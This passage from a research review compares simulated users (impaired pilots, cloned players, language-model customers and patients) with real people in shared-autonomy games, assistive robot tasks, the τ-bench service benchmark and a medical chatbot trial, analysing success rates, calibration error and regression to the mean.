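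The laggy and noisy pilots are both built from a program that can already fly the lander. At the game's 50 steps per second, the laggy pilot keeps an action for about 0.13 seconds on average, then chooses one that suits the lander's current position. A person typically needs longer than that to react, and by then the lander has moved. Beginners may also misjudge how far the lander will drift, which neither simulated pilot does.

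### Twelve players and four drone pilots

Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot, after 20 practice games. Reddy and colleagues made the lander's legs sturdier because the standard game was too hard for people. They set the tolerance to 0.6 by judgment and adjusted the copilot to each participant using that person's games. With the copilot, all 12 landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often.

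The paper shows these rates only in a chart. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) puts the participants' success rate at between 30% and 80%, compared with 24% to 29% for the assisted laggy and noisy pilots. The sturdier legs and personal adjustment could explain much of this difference, so it is more informative to compare each group with the copilot flying alone. In simulation, adding a laggy or noisy pilot raised the number of landings and barely changed the crash rate, which was 16% for the copilot alone. Real people also raised the number of landings, but they crashed significantly more often than the copilot alone.

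Four other people flew a real drone, 20 times alone and 20 times with a copilot. They had to land it on a pad with its camera facing an object, such as a red chair, that the copilot did not know about. They again succeeded more often and crashed less often with the copilot, though Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because the group was small. Here the copilot took over only when the person pressed nothing, so participants turned the drone toward the object and then let the copilot fly it to the pad. The laggy and noisy pilots could not have shown this division of labor, because neither flies differently when a copilot is present.

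### Later copilots for the same game

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tested several new copilots in Lunar Lander with versions of the laggy and noisy pilots, and then with people:

- Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, rewarded the copilot for keeping the pilot's options open. The measure, called empowerment, is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state it leads to. If every action has a certain outcome, this equals the logarithm of the number of states within reach. A steady lander that could reach eight states would have an empowerment of 3 bits, and a tumbling one that could reach two would have 1 bit. Because this takes too long to compute during play, the researchers simulated 10 random continuations and used the variance of the final positions instead.
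- Schaff and Walter had the copilot add a correction to the pilot's command. It learned to make the smallest corrections that kept a score for safe flight above a set level. Its training partners were clones of nine novice players.
- Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, used a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples of its training data, in this case an expert program's actions. The copilot mixes some noise into the pilot's command and then removes it with the network, which pulls the command toward what an expert might do. Too much noise erases the pilot's intention. Training needs no simulated pilot.
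- McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, let a diffusion copilot intervene only when its action was better than the pilot's for every possible landing site. A drift to the left might be right for some site, so the copilot allows it. Tipping over is wrong for all of them.

The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a successful landing, first without and then with the change in question.

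| Change | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | People | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues: ordinary copilot → empowerment copilot | 38 → 37 | 9 → 31 | 17 → 33 | 20 |
| Schaff and Walter: no copilot → correcting copilot | 39 → 62 | 20 → 60 | charted only → 90 | 16 |
| Yoneda and colleagues: no copilot → diffusion copilot | 21 → 75 | 21 → 68 | 2 → 32 | 17 |
| McMahan and colleagues: no copilot → constant diffusion copilot | 61 → 92 | 21 → 75 | 14 → 68 | 8 |
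| McMahan and colleagues: constant → interventional copilot | 92 → 100 | 75 → 83 | 68 → 92 | 8 |

Every change helped people, and simulation also showed a benefit in all but one case. The exception was empowerment with the laggy pilot, where it made no real difference, although it more than tripled the noisy pilot's success. People gained 16 points, which is between the gains for the two simulated pilots. A developer who had tested only with the laggy pilot would have dropped a method that nearly doubled people's landings (p < .0001). Du and colleagues used the laggy pilot to pretrain the copilots for their human study, then adjusted the copilots during the 50 games each participant played with each one.

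The diffusion copilot of Yoneda and colleagues raised success less for people than for simulated pilots. In Lunar Lander, the gains were 47 and 54 percentage points with the simulated pilots and 31 with people. In a variant of the game where the player flies to a target in the air, they were 31 and 25 points with the simulated pilots and 18 with people. Crash rates in Lunar Lander differed more. With the copilot, the simulated pilots crashed or flew out of bounds in 8% to 10% of games, while people did so in 61%, down from 98% without help.

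Yoneda and colleagues also tested a pilot that does nothing. With the copilot, it landed in 27% of games and crashed in 19%. If the human trial used the same noise setting, the human beginners' landing rate was only about five percentage points higher, and they crashed three times as often. The copilot had looked much more useful with the damaged experts because they gave good commands most of the time, which the beginners apparently did not.

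In the study by McMahan and colleagues, the interventional copilot outperformed the constant one by 8 points with both simulated pilots and by almost 24 points with people. With the constant copilot, 28% of people's games ended with neither a crash nor a proper landing, because time ran out or the lander came down outside the flags. This almost never happened with the interventional copilot. For the noisy pilot, the share of such games fell only from 22% to 14%, perhaps because it kept making random moves where a person would have finished the landing. However, people crashed more often with the interventional copilot (8.2%) than with the constant one (3.6%), so the choice between them depends partly on how serious a crash would be.

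McMahan and colleagues also prove that their copilot will not make a near-perfect pilot perform worse, and that a very poor pilot with the copilot will do no worse than the copilot's own policy. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the copilot almost never intervenes with a near-perfect pilot and almost always does with a very poor one, so performance must be close to that of whichever is in control. The proof also assumes that the pilot does not adapt to the copilot.

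### A copilot that failed with its own training partners

The largest level error comes from Schaff and Walter. Their copilot landed in 0.3% of games with the cloned pilots it had trained with, but in 90% with people. Circular tests like this usually overstate an agent's performance, but this one understated it.

The problem was the clones, which crashed in 99.6% of games when they flew alone. The copilot cut this to 1.5%, so it had learned to keep the lander in the air. But it had no information about where the flags were, and the clones could not steer well enough to reach them. People presumably could, once the copilot was keeping the lander upright. A simulated human can therefore be useful for training an assistive agent even if it is a very poor test of one.

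A developer choosing by simulated success rate would not have picked the clone-trained copilot, the only one Schaff and Walter tested with people. The copilot trained with the noisy pilot landed more often with all three simulated pilots: 83% to 62% with the laggy pilot, 87% to 60% with the noisy pilot and 15% to 0.3% with the clones. The clone-trained copilot's one clear advantage was that it kept the clones from crashing, whereas they crashed in 48% of games with the noisy-trained copilot. The clone-trained copilot did very well with people, but the noisy-trained one might have done as well or better, so the result does not show that the simulated ranking was wrong.

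A repeat of the comparison used a simulated drone and another 16 people. With simulated pilots, the clone-trained copilot raised the laggy pilot's success only from 68% to 69% and the noisy pilot's from 77% to 87%. The human participants' gains were also less consistent than in Lunar Lander. Seven of the 16 reached the target significantly more often with the copilot, and 11 crashed significantly less often.

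Another simulated person also failed because it lacked initiative. Before their game study, Du and colleagues tested robots in a grid world where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who wanted to reach a certain square. The robots could move the blocks. When the person was boxed in at the center and any square could be the goal, a robot that inferred the goal succeeded in only half the trials, while an empowerment robot always succeeded. The goal-inferring robot sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The simulated person then waited beside the block forever, so the robot learned nothing more. A real person would probably have tried to signal the mistake, much as the participants in *Watch-And-Help* worked around a misguided helper. This comparison had no human participants, so the size of empowerment's advantage with people is unknown.

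### One name for several pilots

The laggy pilot can differ between studies. Without help, it landed in 12% of games for Du and colleagues, 15% for Reddy and colleagues and 61% for McMahan and colleagues. Each team made its pilot by impairing its own expert, and the versions of the game differed. Schaff and Walter also had their noisy pilot act at random on half the steps instead of 30%.

People vary at least as much. Unaided participants landed in 2% of games in the 2023 study and 14% in the 2024 study. With a constant diffusion copilot, they landed in 32% and 68%. The 2023 participants had 10 practice games and 10 test games with each setup, while the 2024 participants played 90 games in each condition. Practice probably explains some of the difference, though the two teams also placed the landing sites differently. A simulated pilot that matched the 2023 participants' results would have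 been too unskilled to represent the 2024 participants.

Players within a group also differed. McMahan and colleagues report a spread of 16.8 percentage points around the average unaided success rate of 14%. The paper labels this a standard error, but it is presumably a standard deviation, because the standard error for eight people averaging 14% can't exceed about 13 points. A simulated pilot with a 14% success rate might therefore resemble few of these players.

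### Whether people felt in control

A copilot could raise the landing rate by ignoring the pilot as much as possible, so it matters whether people feel that they are still flying. Two of the studies included questions about this. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Du and colleagues' empowerment copilot 4.7 for "sufficient control over the lander's movement" and the ordinary copilot 3.6. The difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions (p = .175). Participants also leaned toward agreeing that the empowerment copilot often overrode useful commands (4.5, compared with 5.35 for the ordinary one). They agreed more clearly that it made parts of the task easier.

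McMahan and colleagues asked people how much in control they felt and how much their inputs affected the lander's path. They asked these separately because even someone who flies alone may not feel in control if they keep crashing. People rated the interventional copilot significantly higher than the constant one on both questions. They rated the effect of their inputs about the same with the interventional copilot as when flying alone.

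Two studies, one by Schaff and Walter and one by Yoneda and colleagues, instead asked participants whether the copilot was helpful, consistent, responsive, collaborative and trustworthy. In Lunar Lander, both copilots scored higher on all five than an unnamed alternative that left commands unchanged. The higher score for consistency is odd, since a program that never changes a command is as consistent as possible. Schaff and Walter suggest that participants were unfamiliar with how the lander moves and may have blamed the inactive copilot for the game's physics. In the drone task, participants often complained that the copilot steadied the drone by overriding their commands, which led to more games running out of time.

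Researchers can use simulation to count how often a copilot overrides a pilot. McMahan and colleagues found that their copilot intervened more when a simulated pilot was acting on its fault than when the pilot was following the expert. That is a sensible check, but a count can't show whether a person welcomes or resents an intervention just before touchdown.

### Robots that feed, scratch and wash

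To simulate a person being fed by a robot, researchers need a realistic body as well as realistic behavior. Assistive Gym is an open-source physics simulator for physical care tasks like this one. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) extends it so that real people can take the simulated patient's place, while the robot remains simulated. The participant wears a virtual reality headset and holds two controllers, which move the patient's head, waist and arms.

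The researchers worked with four tasks, each with its own definition of success:

- In feeding, at least 75% of the food on the spoon has to reach the mouth.
- In drinking, at least 75% of the water has to reach the mouth.
- In itch scratching, the robot has to make at least 25 scratching motions near a spot on the right arm.
- In bed bathing, it has to wipe at least 30% of the markers off the right arm.

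Erickson and colleagues trained eight policies, one for each task on each of two robots, with 50,000 simulated trials per policy. The simulated patient was a man or woman of median size who held one pose throughout a trial. Arm poses or head angles varied between trials, but torso height did not, and the waist never bent. The policies reacted only to the current positions of the body and the robot, so the researchers expected them to work with people without any model of how people move.

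When lab members tried the policies in virtual reality, the scratching and bathing robots often failed to move their tools closer to the body. The team traced this mainly to height and posture, since leaning a little or having a longer torso puts a person's arm where no simulated patient's arm had been.

They then changed only the simulated bodies. Before each training trial, the program chose a random torso height between 50 and 70 cm for men or 44 and 64 cm for women, and turned each of the three waist joints by up to 10 degrees in either direction. They retrained all eight policies with the same method. The revised policies had about the same success rates and rewards with simulated patients as the originals, so a developer who tested only in simulation would have had no reason to prefer them.

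Eight people aged 19 to 24, none of them disabled, then tried both versions of every task on both robots, in 128 trials of 20 seconds each. The original policies performed poorly, and the revised ones did significantly better on both the task measures and the participants' ratings. Participants disagreed that the robots had succeeded in helping them under the original policies, but agreed that they had under the revised ones. A large difference between agents appeared only when people took part, as with the Counter Circuit cooks that Liang and colleagues compared.

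Before each task, participants practiced working with the robot in a trial that always used a revised policy. They may have picked up habits that suited the revised policies better than the originals, which could have widened the gap between them. But this can't explain the failures that lab members saw before the revised policies existed.

The participants could also lean toward the spoon or hold out an arm to the washcloth, which people with little movement may be unable to do. The robots may therefore succeed less often with the patients they are meant for. The participants' torsos measured 51 to 58 cm, so the trial included no one near the ends of the range used to train the revised policies.

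## Language-model customers and human customers on the same service tasks

A simulated customer in a text chat only has to write messages, which language models do fluently. Two studies from 2026 had people take the simulated customer's role in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, to measure how well the simulation can replace a real customer.

### A service task in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) has 115 tasks set in a fictional shop and 50 at a fictional airline. The customer's instructions give an identity, a goal and some preferences. The agent receives the company's rules and software tools, and the customer never sees the database that those tools change.

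In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should return the bottle and make no exchange. It passes if the final database shows exactly that and the agent's messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The check ignores how the conversation reached this result, so an agent that returned the bottle without asking for confirmation would pass despite breaking the shop's rules.

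The simulated customer's wording is partly random, so an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as the agent, succeeded on about 61% of single tries at shop tasks but had a less than 25% chance of succeeding at the same task eight times in a row. The two figures would be equal if the agent solved each task either every time or never.

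They also tried four ways of prompting the simulated customer and read 50 failed airline conversations for each to see who was to blame. They blamed the customer for at most 4% of the failures with each method. This suggests that the simulated customer rarely spoiled a task by departing from its instructions. It does not show that the simulated customer behaves like a person, since real customers may be vaguer or less patient than a simulated one is instructed to be.

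### Thirty-one simulated customers and 451 people

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the agent and tried 31 language models as the customer, including four that other researchers had trained to imitate users or characters. Their three batches of human conversations each covered all 165 tasks once, making 495 conversations in total.

The researchers used GPT-5 to filter out human conversations in which the participant failed to play the role or answer the survey responsibly. One researcher also labeled 51 conversations. The filter kept 2 of the 11 labeled bad and removed 6 of the 40 labeled good. If it was more likely to remove curt or confused customers, the remaining participants resemble the simulated customers more than the full group would.

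The comparison covers four kinds of behavior, each with several measures. These are some of the largest differences. UserLM-8B and CoSER-8B are two of the specially trained models.

| Behavior | Measure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
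| Information pattern | Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o), 16.5% (CoSER-8B) |

To turn such differences into scores, Zhou and colleagues use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If a measure has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

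$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o gets a politeness score of 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48, and a score of about 7 for its share of short messages. A behavior's score is the average of the scores for its measures. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two values, so 1% against 2% scores the same as 30% against 60%, and a rare habit can count as much as a common one.

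The scores also compare only averages, so a simulator could get a perfect score without resembling any individual customer.

Zhou and colleagues identify each behavior by matching simple word patterns, which is a particular problem for reactions to errors. The word "instead" counts as a sign of changing strategy, so a participant who opened by asking to exchange a luggage set for the same one in red "instead" might be counted, although the agent had not yet made an error. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the matching messages followed an error.

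### The calibration error and the combined index

Both studies measure level error as expected calibration error (ECE), using the miscalibration formula of Seshadri and colleagues. The formula takes the weighted average of the absolute gaps between simulated and human success rates at each level of difficulty. An error of 0.10 means that the rates differ by 10 percentage points on average. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bins by the agent's average success rate across all the simulators and weight each bin by its number of tasks.

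The error between batches of people was 0.081. Much of this is probably chance, because each batch has only one conversation per task and the error uses absolute values, so random differences don't cancel out. If the tasks were spread evenly over the bins, two batches with identical underlying success rates would still differ by roughly 0.09 on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error of the models, 0.081, the same as between batches of people. The error was 0.096 for GPT-4o, 0.119 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.339 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

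The User-Sim Index combines everything into one number from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

$D_1$ to $D_4$ are the behavior scores, and Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, at 76.0. People compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 72.1.

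The accuracy of the agent's success rate counts for only one sixth of the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the lowest calibration error, came 28th of 31 because its conversations were unlike people's. A developer who wants an accurate success rate might therefore choose a simulator ranked near the bottom, but one who wants realistic transcripts for training an agent would have reason to avoid it.

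### Why agents did better with simulated customers

The agent passed the automatic check 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one, a level error of about 14 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer information, stay polite and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes.

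In one of their examples, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and had to ask again. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it could not remember the order number, and the agent found the order at once. The human needed eight messages to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o.

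When an airline agent looked up the wrong reservation, a participant replied with variations of "wrong reservation" and little else. The simulated customer apologized, asked for help and told the agent to add bags to one of the other bookings. People also used more accusatory language than any of the simulators did.

These examples make the explanation plausible, but the study does not establish which habits raise the agent's success rate. UserLM-8B gave almost twice as many identifiers per message as people did, yet the agent did worse with it than with people, as it did with all four specially trained models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following. Some simulators opened the conversation by introducing themselves as the service agent. A simulator can thus make the task easier by giving too much information and harder by failing to stay in the customer's role, and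 the success rate shows only the net effect. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one habit at a time. Zhou and colleagues instead tried a prompt that changed several at once, and the calibration error rose.

### The simulator as judge

After each conversation, participants answered questions about the agent, and language models answered the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent more human-like than participants did, by 1.11 points on a three-option scale, or 55% of the range from the lowest answer to the highest. Its ratings of customers' willingness to use the agent again were also higher, by 0.83 points on a five-option scale (21% of the range), and its overall score was higher by 18% of the range. It rated task completion slightly lower than participants did, by 0.15 points.

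The participant had to wait for answers and repeat information, whereas the judge only had to read the transcript. That may explain why errors were larger on questions about the experience than on the question about the outcome.

Of all the simulators, Claude 3 Haiku gave ratings closest to people's, with a rating score of 78.3, but its communication style was the least like theirs, with a score of 22.1. The rating score is 100 minus the average difference between a simulator's ratings and people's, as a percentage of the scale. If people used the five options equally often, giving every conversation the middle rating would score 70, so the general-purpose models' scores of 69 to 78 are not impressive.

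People's rating score of 97.4 is hard to interpret. It implies an average difference of 2.6% of the scale, but a single step on a five-option question is 25%. Different people rating different conversations are unlikely to agree that closely on individual tasks. The score may come from comparing group averages, which would make it easier to reach than the simulators' scores. If people scored 80 on ratings, their index would fall from 92.7 to about 90, still well above the best simulator.

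### When the automatic check and the customer disagree

People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The pass rate was 63.6%, so about 315 of the 495 conversations passed and 180 failed. The participant's judgment therefore differed from the check's result in roughly 230 conversations, or nearly half. The overall rates don't show this disagreement, because people judged about 68% of all conversations successful, close to the 63.6% that passed.

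Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check does not measure most of what users care about. People's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also almost the same whether or not the conversation had passed the check.

The check can be right even when the participant disagrees with it. Participants cannot see the database and never receive a lamp, so they have no way to notice if the agent orders the wrong one and reports that all is well. Some of the disagreement in the other direction may come from correct refusals, which had their own answer in the survey. The check passed 81% of the conversations with this answer. If these conversations count toward the 33%, some of the participants were reporting that they hadn't got what they wanted in conversations that passed because the agent was right to refuse.

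Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark also has errors, including tasks with faulty checks. These errors matter less when comparing people with simulators, because the same checks apply to both, but they make 63.6% a doubtful estimate of how often the agent actually served its customers.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks and more varied people, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first tried four language models as the customer on all 115 shop tasks, with three runs each. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest and lowest rates differ by almost 9 percentage points, so two companies that tested the same agent with different simulators could report quite different results. Seshadri and colleagues note that some of the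 spread may come from newer models having seen the tasks in training.

The human study used 18 tasks. To choose them, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three tasks from each of the six levels. Each participant did two tasks from the harder half and two from the easier half. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English, a group of 22.

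| Group | Age | Success rate | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
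| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The success rate for all US participants was 45.2%. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4%. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for the Standard American English group (p < .001). The gap between the two dialect groups was 8 percentage points in the youngest age group and 19 in the oldest. The differences between countries were not significant.

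The study cannot show that dialect itself caused the gap, because all the Standard American English speakers were White, all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, and participants reported their own dialect. On average, the two groups wrote messages of nearly the same length and politeness. But the agent took the right action with wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 25.2% of conversations with Standard American English speakers and 39.0% of those with African American Vernacular English speakers.

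A simulator that doesn't represent any of these differences gives one score for all customers. That score was closer to the results of the Standard American English group, so a company using it would get the least accurate estimate for the customers its agent served worst.

### Who caused the failures

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40% of the failures with simulated customers and 62% of those with people. Developers who rely on simulated tests may therefore focus more on the agent's errors and less on misunderstandings between the agent and its users.

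The 40% is also far above the 4% at most that Yao and colleagues attributed to the simulated customer. They studied the airline instead of the shop and used an earlier model as the customer. Readers may also disagree about whether an error is the customer's or the agent's. If a simulated customer approves the wrong lamp, for example, one reader may blame the customer for approving it and another may blame the agent for offering it.

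Some of the human failures probably occurred because participants were acting out someone else's problem. In one task, the customer's card can't cover the order total. The customer has to ask whether another card can cover the difference, then about canceling the most expensive item, then about switching everything to cheaper versions, and finally about canceling the whole order. A participant who skips a step may fail the check. A real customer in this situation would have no script to follow, and could cancel the order straight away if they wanted to. The success rates with people in both studies may therefore be lower than the same agents would achieve with real customers.

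### The hardest tasks and regression to the mean

Seshadri and colleagues claim that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks. On the three tasks that GPT-4o had failed all five times with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. However, choosing tasks because of those failures would produce such a gap even if simulated customers behaved exactly like people.

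A task with a true success rate of $p$ fails five times in a row with probability $(1-p)^5$. About one in three tasks with a rate of 20% therefore lands in the 0% level through bad luck ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and about one in six tasks with a rate of 30% does too. When people then try these tasks, the bad luck is not repeated and the average success rate rises. This effect, called regression to the mean, also lowers the average for tasks that succeeded five times out of five.

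The size of the effect depends on how the true success rates are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the expected true rate of a task with $k$ successes in five runs is

$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid k] = \frac{k+1}{7}$$

This gives 14% for tasks in the 0% level and 86% for those in the 100% level. Yao and colleagues report 61% for one success and just under 25% for eight in a row, and a curve fitted to those figures gives about 13% for the 0% level. Regression to the mean can therefore explain almost half of the 30.8%.

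It also inflates the calibration error. If the rates are evenly spread, a simulated customer that behaves exactly like people would be off by 14, 9, 3, 3, 9 and 14 points at the six levels, an average of 8.6, before any chance variation among the participants. Seshadri and colleagues report an error of 15.1 for the US.

A separate experiment in the paper also serves as a check on this argument, though that was not its purpose. The simulated customer was told to be less polite, and each of the 18 tasks was run five more times. Eleven tasks moved to a different level, which the paper interprets as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But if the true rates are evenly spread, repeating the five runs with the original prompt would also move about 11 of the 18. The overall success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations out of 90, which is well within chance.

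The rest of the gap on the hardest tasks, about 17 points, could be real. If GPT-4o misreads an instruction the same way every time it plays the customer, the task will always fail in simulation even though people have no trouble with it. This is plausible because simulated customers caused 40% of the failures in simulation. But only three tasks were at this level, and a different three might have had a much smaller gap.

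Regression to the mean does not explain why US participants succeeded only 39.0% of the time at the 60% level, where the expected true rate is 57%. This result again comes from just three tasks. At the other four levels, the published averages imply that simulation overestimated success by about 10 points on average.

The researchers could have removed the bias by rerunning the simulated customers on the 18 chosen tasks, keeping each task in its original level, and comparing people with the new results. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid the problem by averaging over 31 simulators with three runs each, so luck affects a task's measured difficulty much less.

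Choosing three tasks from each level also fixes the average simulated success rate at 50%, the average of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. On the full set of shop tasks, the same agent and simulated customer succeeded 67.8% of the time, so the selected tasks are harder than the full set. The gap between 50% and the 45.2% for US participants applies to this harder mix. If simulation mainly overestimates success on easier tasks, the gap could be larger on the full set.

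### What one agent leaves open

In both studies, agents did better with most simulated customers than with people, and simulated customers were about twice as polite or more. Seshadri and colleagues found polite words in 39.2% of simulated messages and 19.9% of human ones. Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues found that both kinds of customer averaged about 13 words per message.

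Each study tested only one agent with people, so the ranking of agents could still reverse if some benefit more than others from an easy customer. For example, one agent might be able to find an account from a bare name and ZIP code, while another needs those details in a full sentence. The simulated customer always gives them in a full sentence, so the two agents would look equally good.

GPT-5.2 succeeded with 63.6% of people and GPT-4o with 45.2% of US participants. These rates can't be compared directly because the studies used different tasks, and one set was deliberately balanced to include more hard ones.

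Zhou and colleagues also ran five of the simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simulators ranked in nearly the same order on the index, which suggests that some are more realistic than others whichever agent they talk to. However, the calibration error of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.339 to 0.105. Its success rates evidently changed a great deal with the new agent, while the human rates still came from conversations with GPT-5.2. A simulator this sensitive to the choice of agent could exaggerate or reverse the difference between two agents. Testing this would require human conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as well.

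## Trials of chatbots with the general public

Neither τ-bench study included people who did the task without the agent, so neither could show whether the agent helped. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of medical chatbots that had such a control group. In the trial, 1,298 UK adults said what they would do about an illness described to them in writing.

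### The medical trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options were self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included irrelevant details. Participants chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant. Four other doctors independently listed plausible conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of them.

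Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used the chatbot GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers in total.

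The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. In another test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model in turn.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | about 43% |

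The paper plots the control group's rates but does not give the figures, so the last row is an estimate from the published statistics. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care.

The scoring may exaggerate how much better the models alone were at naming conditions than people using them. One match was enough for an answer to count as correct, so longer lists had a better chance. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked for every relevant condition may list many more. List length could not affect the scores for level of care, because only one level could be chosen, and the gap there was much smaller, at about 12 points or slightly more.

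The models also differed less when people used them. On their own, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%, a gap of 16 points. The published test statistics imply that people using the two models were at most about 3 points apart. A health service that picked GPT-4o for its large lead would therefore have gained little.

### Where the conversations broke down

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 91% to 99% of the time. When participants described the scenario in their own words, the models named one in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants then left many of these conditions out of their answers.

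The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from these suggestions at random, since 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants mostly asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest. The chatbots also made mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

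*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, includes messages from two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but GPT-4o advised one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room.

Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second participant had mentioned an important symptom, the sudden onset of the headache, and GPT-4o cited it in its reply. GPT-4o could still have asked the first participant how the headache began, as a doctor would.

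### How well simulated patients predicted real ones

With simulated patients, accuracy in naming conditions fell from 94.9% to 60.7%, but with real people it was at least 26 points lower still. Accuracy in choosing the level of care did not fall with simulated patients, and it was at least 13 points lower with real people.

The researchers also tested whether simulated patients and people found the same scenarios difficult. For each model, they fitted a line predicting a scenario's human score from its simulated score. A slope of 1 means that if one scenario's simulated score is 10 points higher than another's, its human score is also 10 points higher on average. A slope of 0 means that the simulated scores do not help predict the human ones.

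| Model consulted | Slope, level of care | Slope, naming conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Bean and colleagues call the relationship between simulated and human scores for the level of care weak, but the slopes make it look weaker than it is. Simulated patients scored either 0% or 100% in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, while human scores varied less. For GPT-4o, a slope of 0.33 means that people scored about 33 percentage points higher on scenarios where simulated patients were always right than on those where simulated patients were always wrong. That could help a developer find difficult scenarios, although with only ten scenarios the true slope could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.58. The simulated scores did not predict how well people named conditions.

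The all-or-nothing scores probably arose because GPT-4o played every patient with the same instructions. Among real people with the same headache, only some mention that it was sudden, so only some get good advice. A simulation in which every patient writes nearly the same message cannot estimate how many people will be misled.

### Older models and invented illnesses

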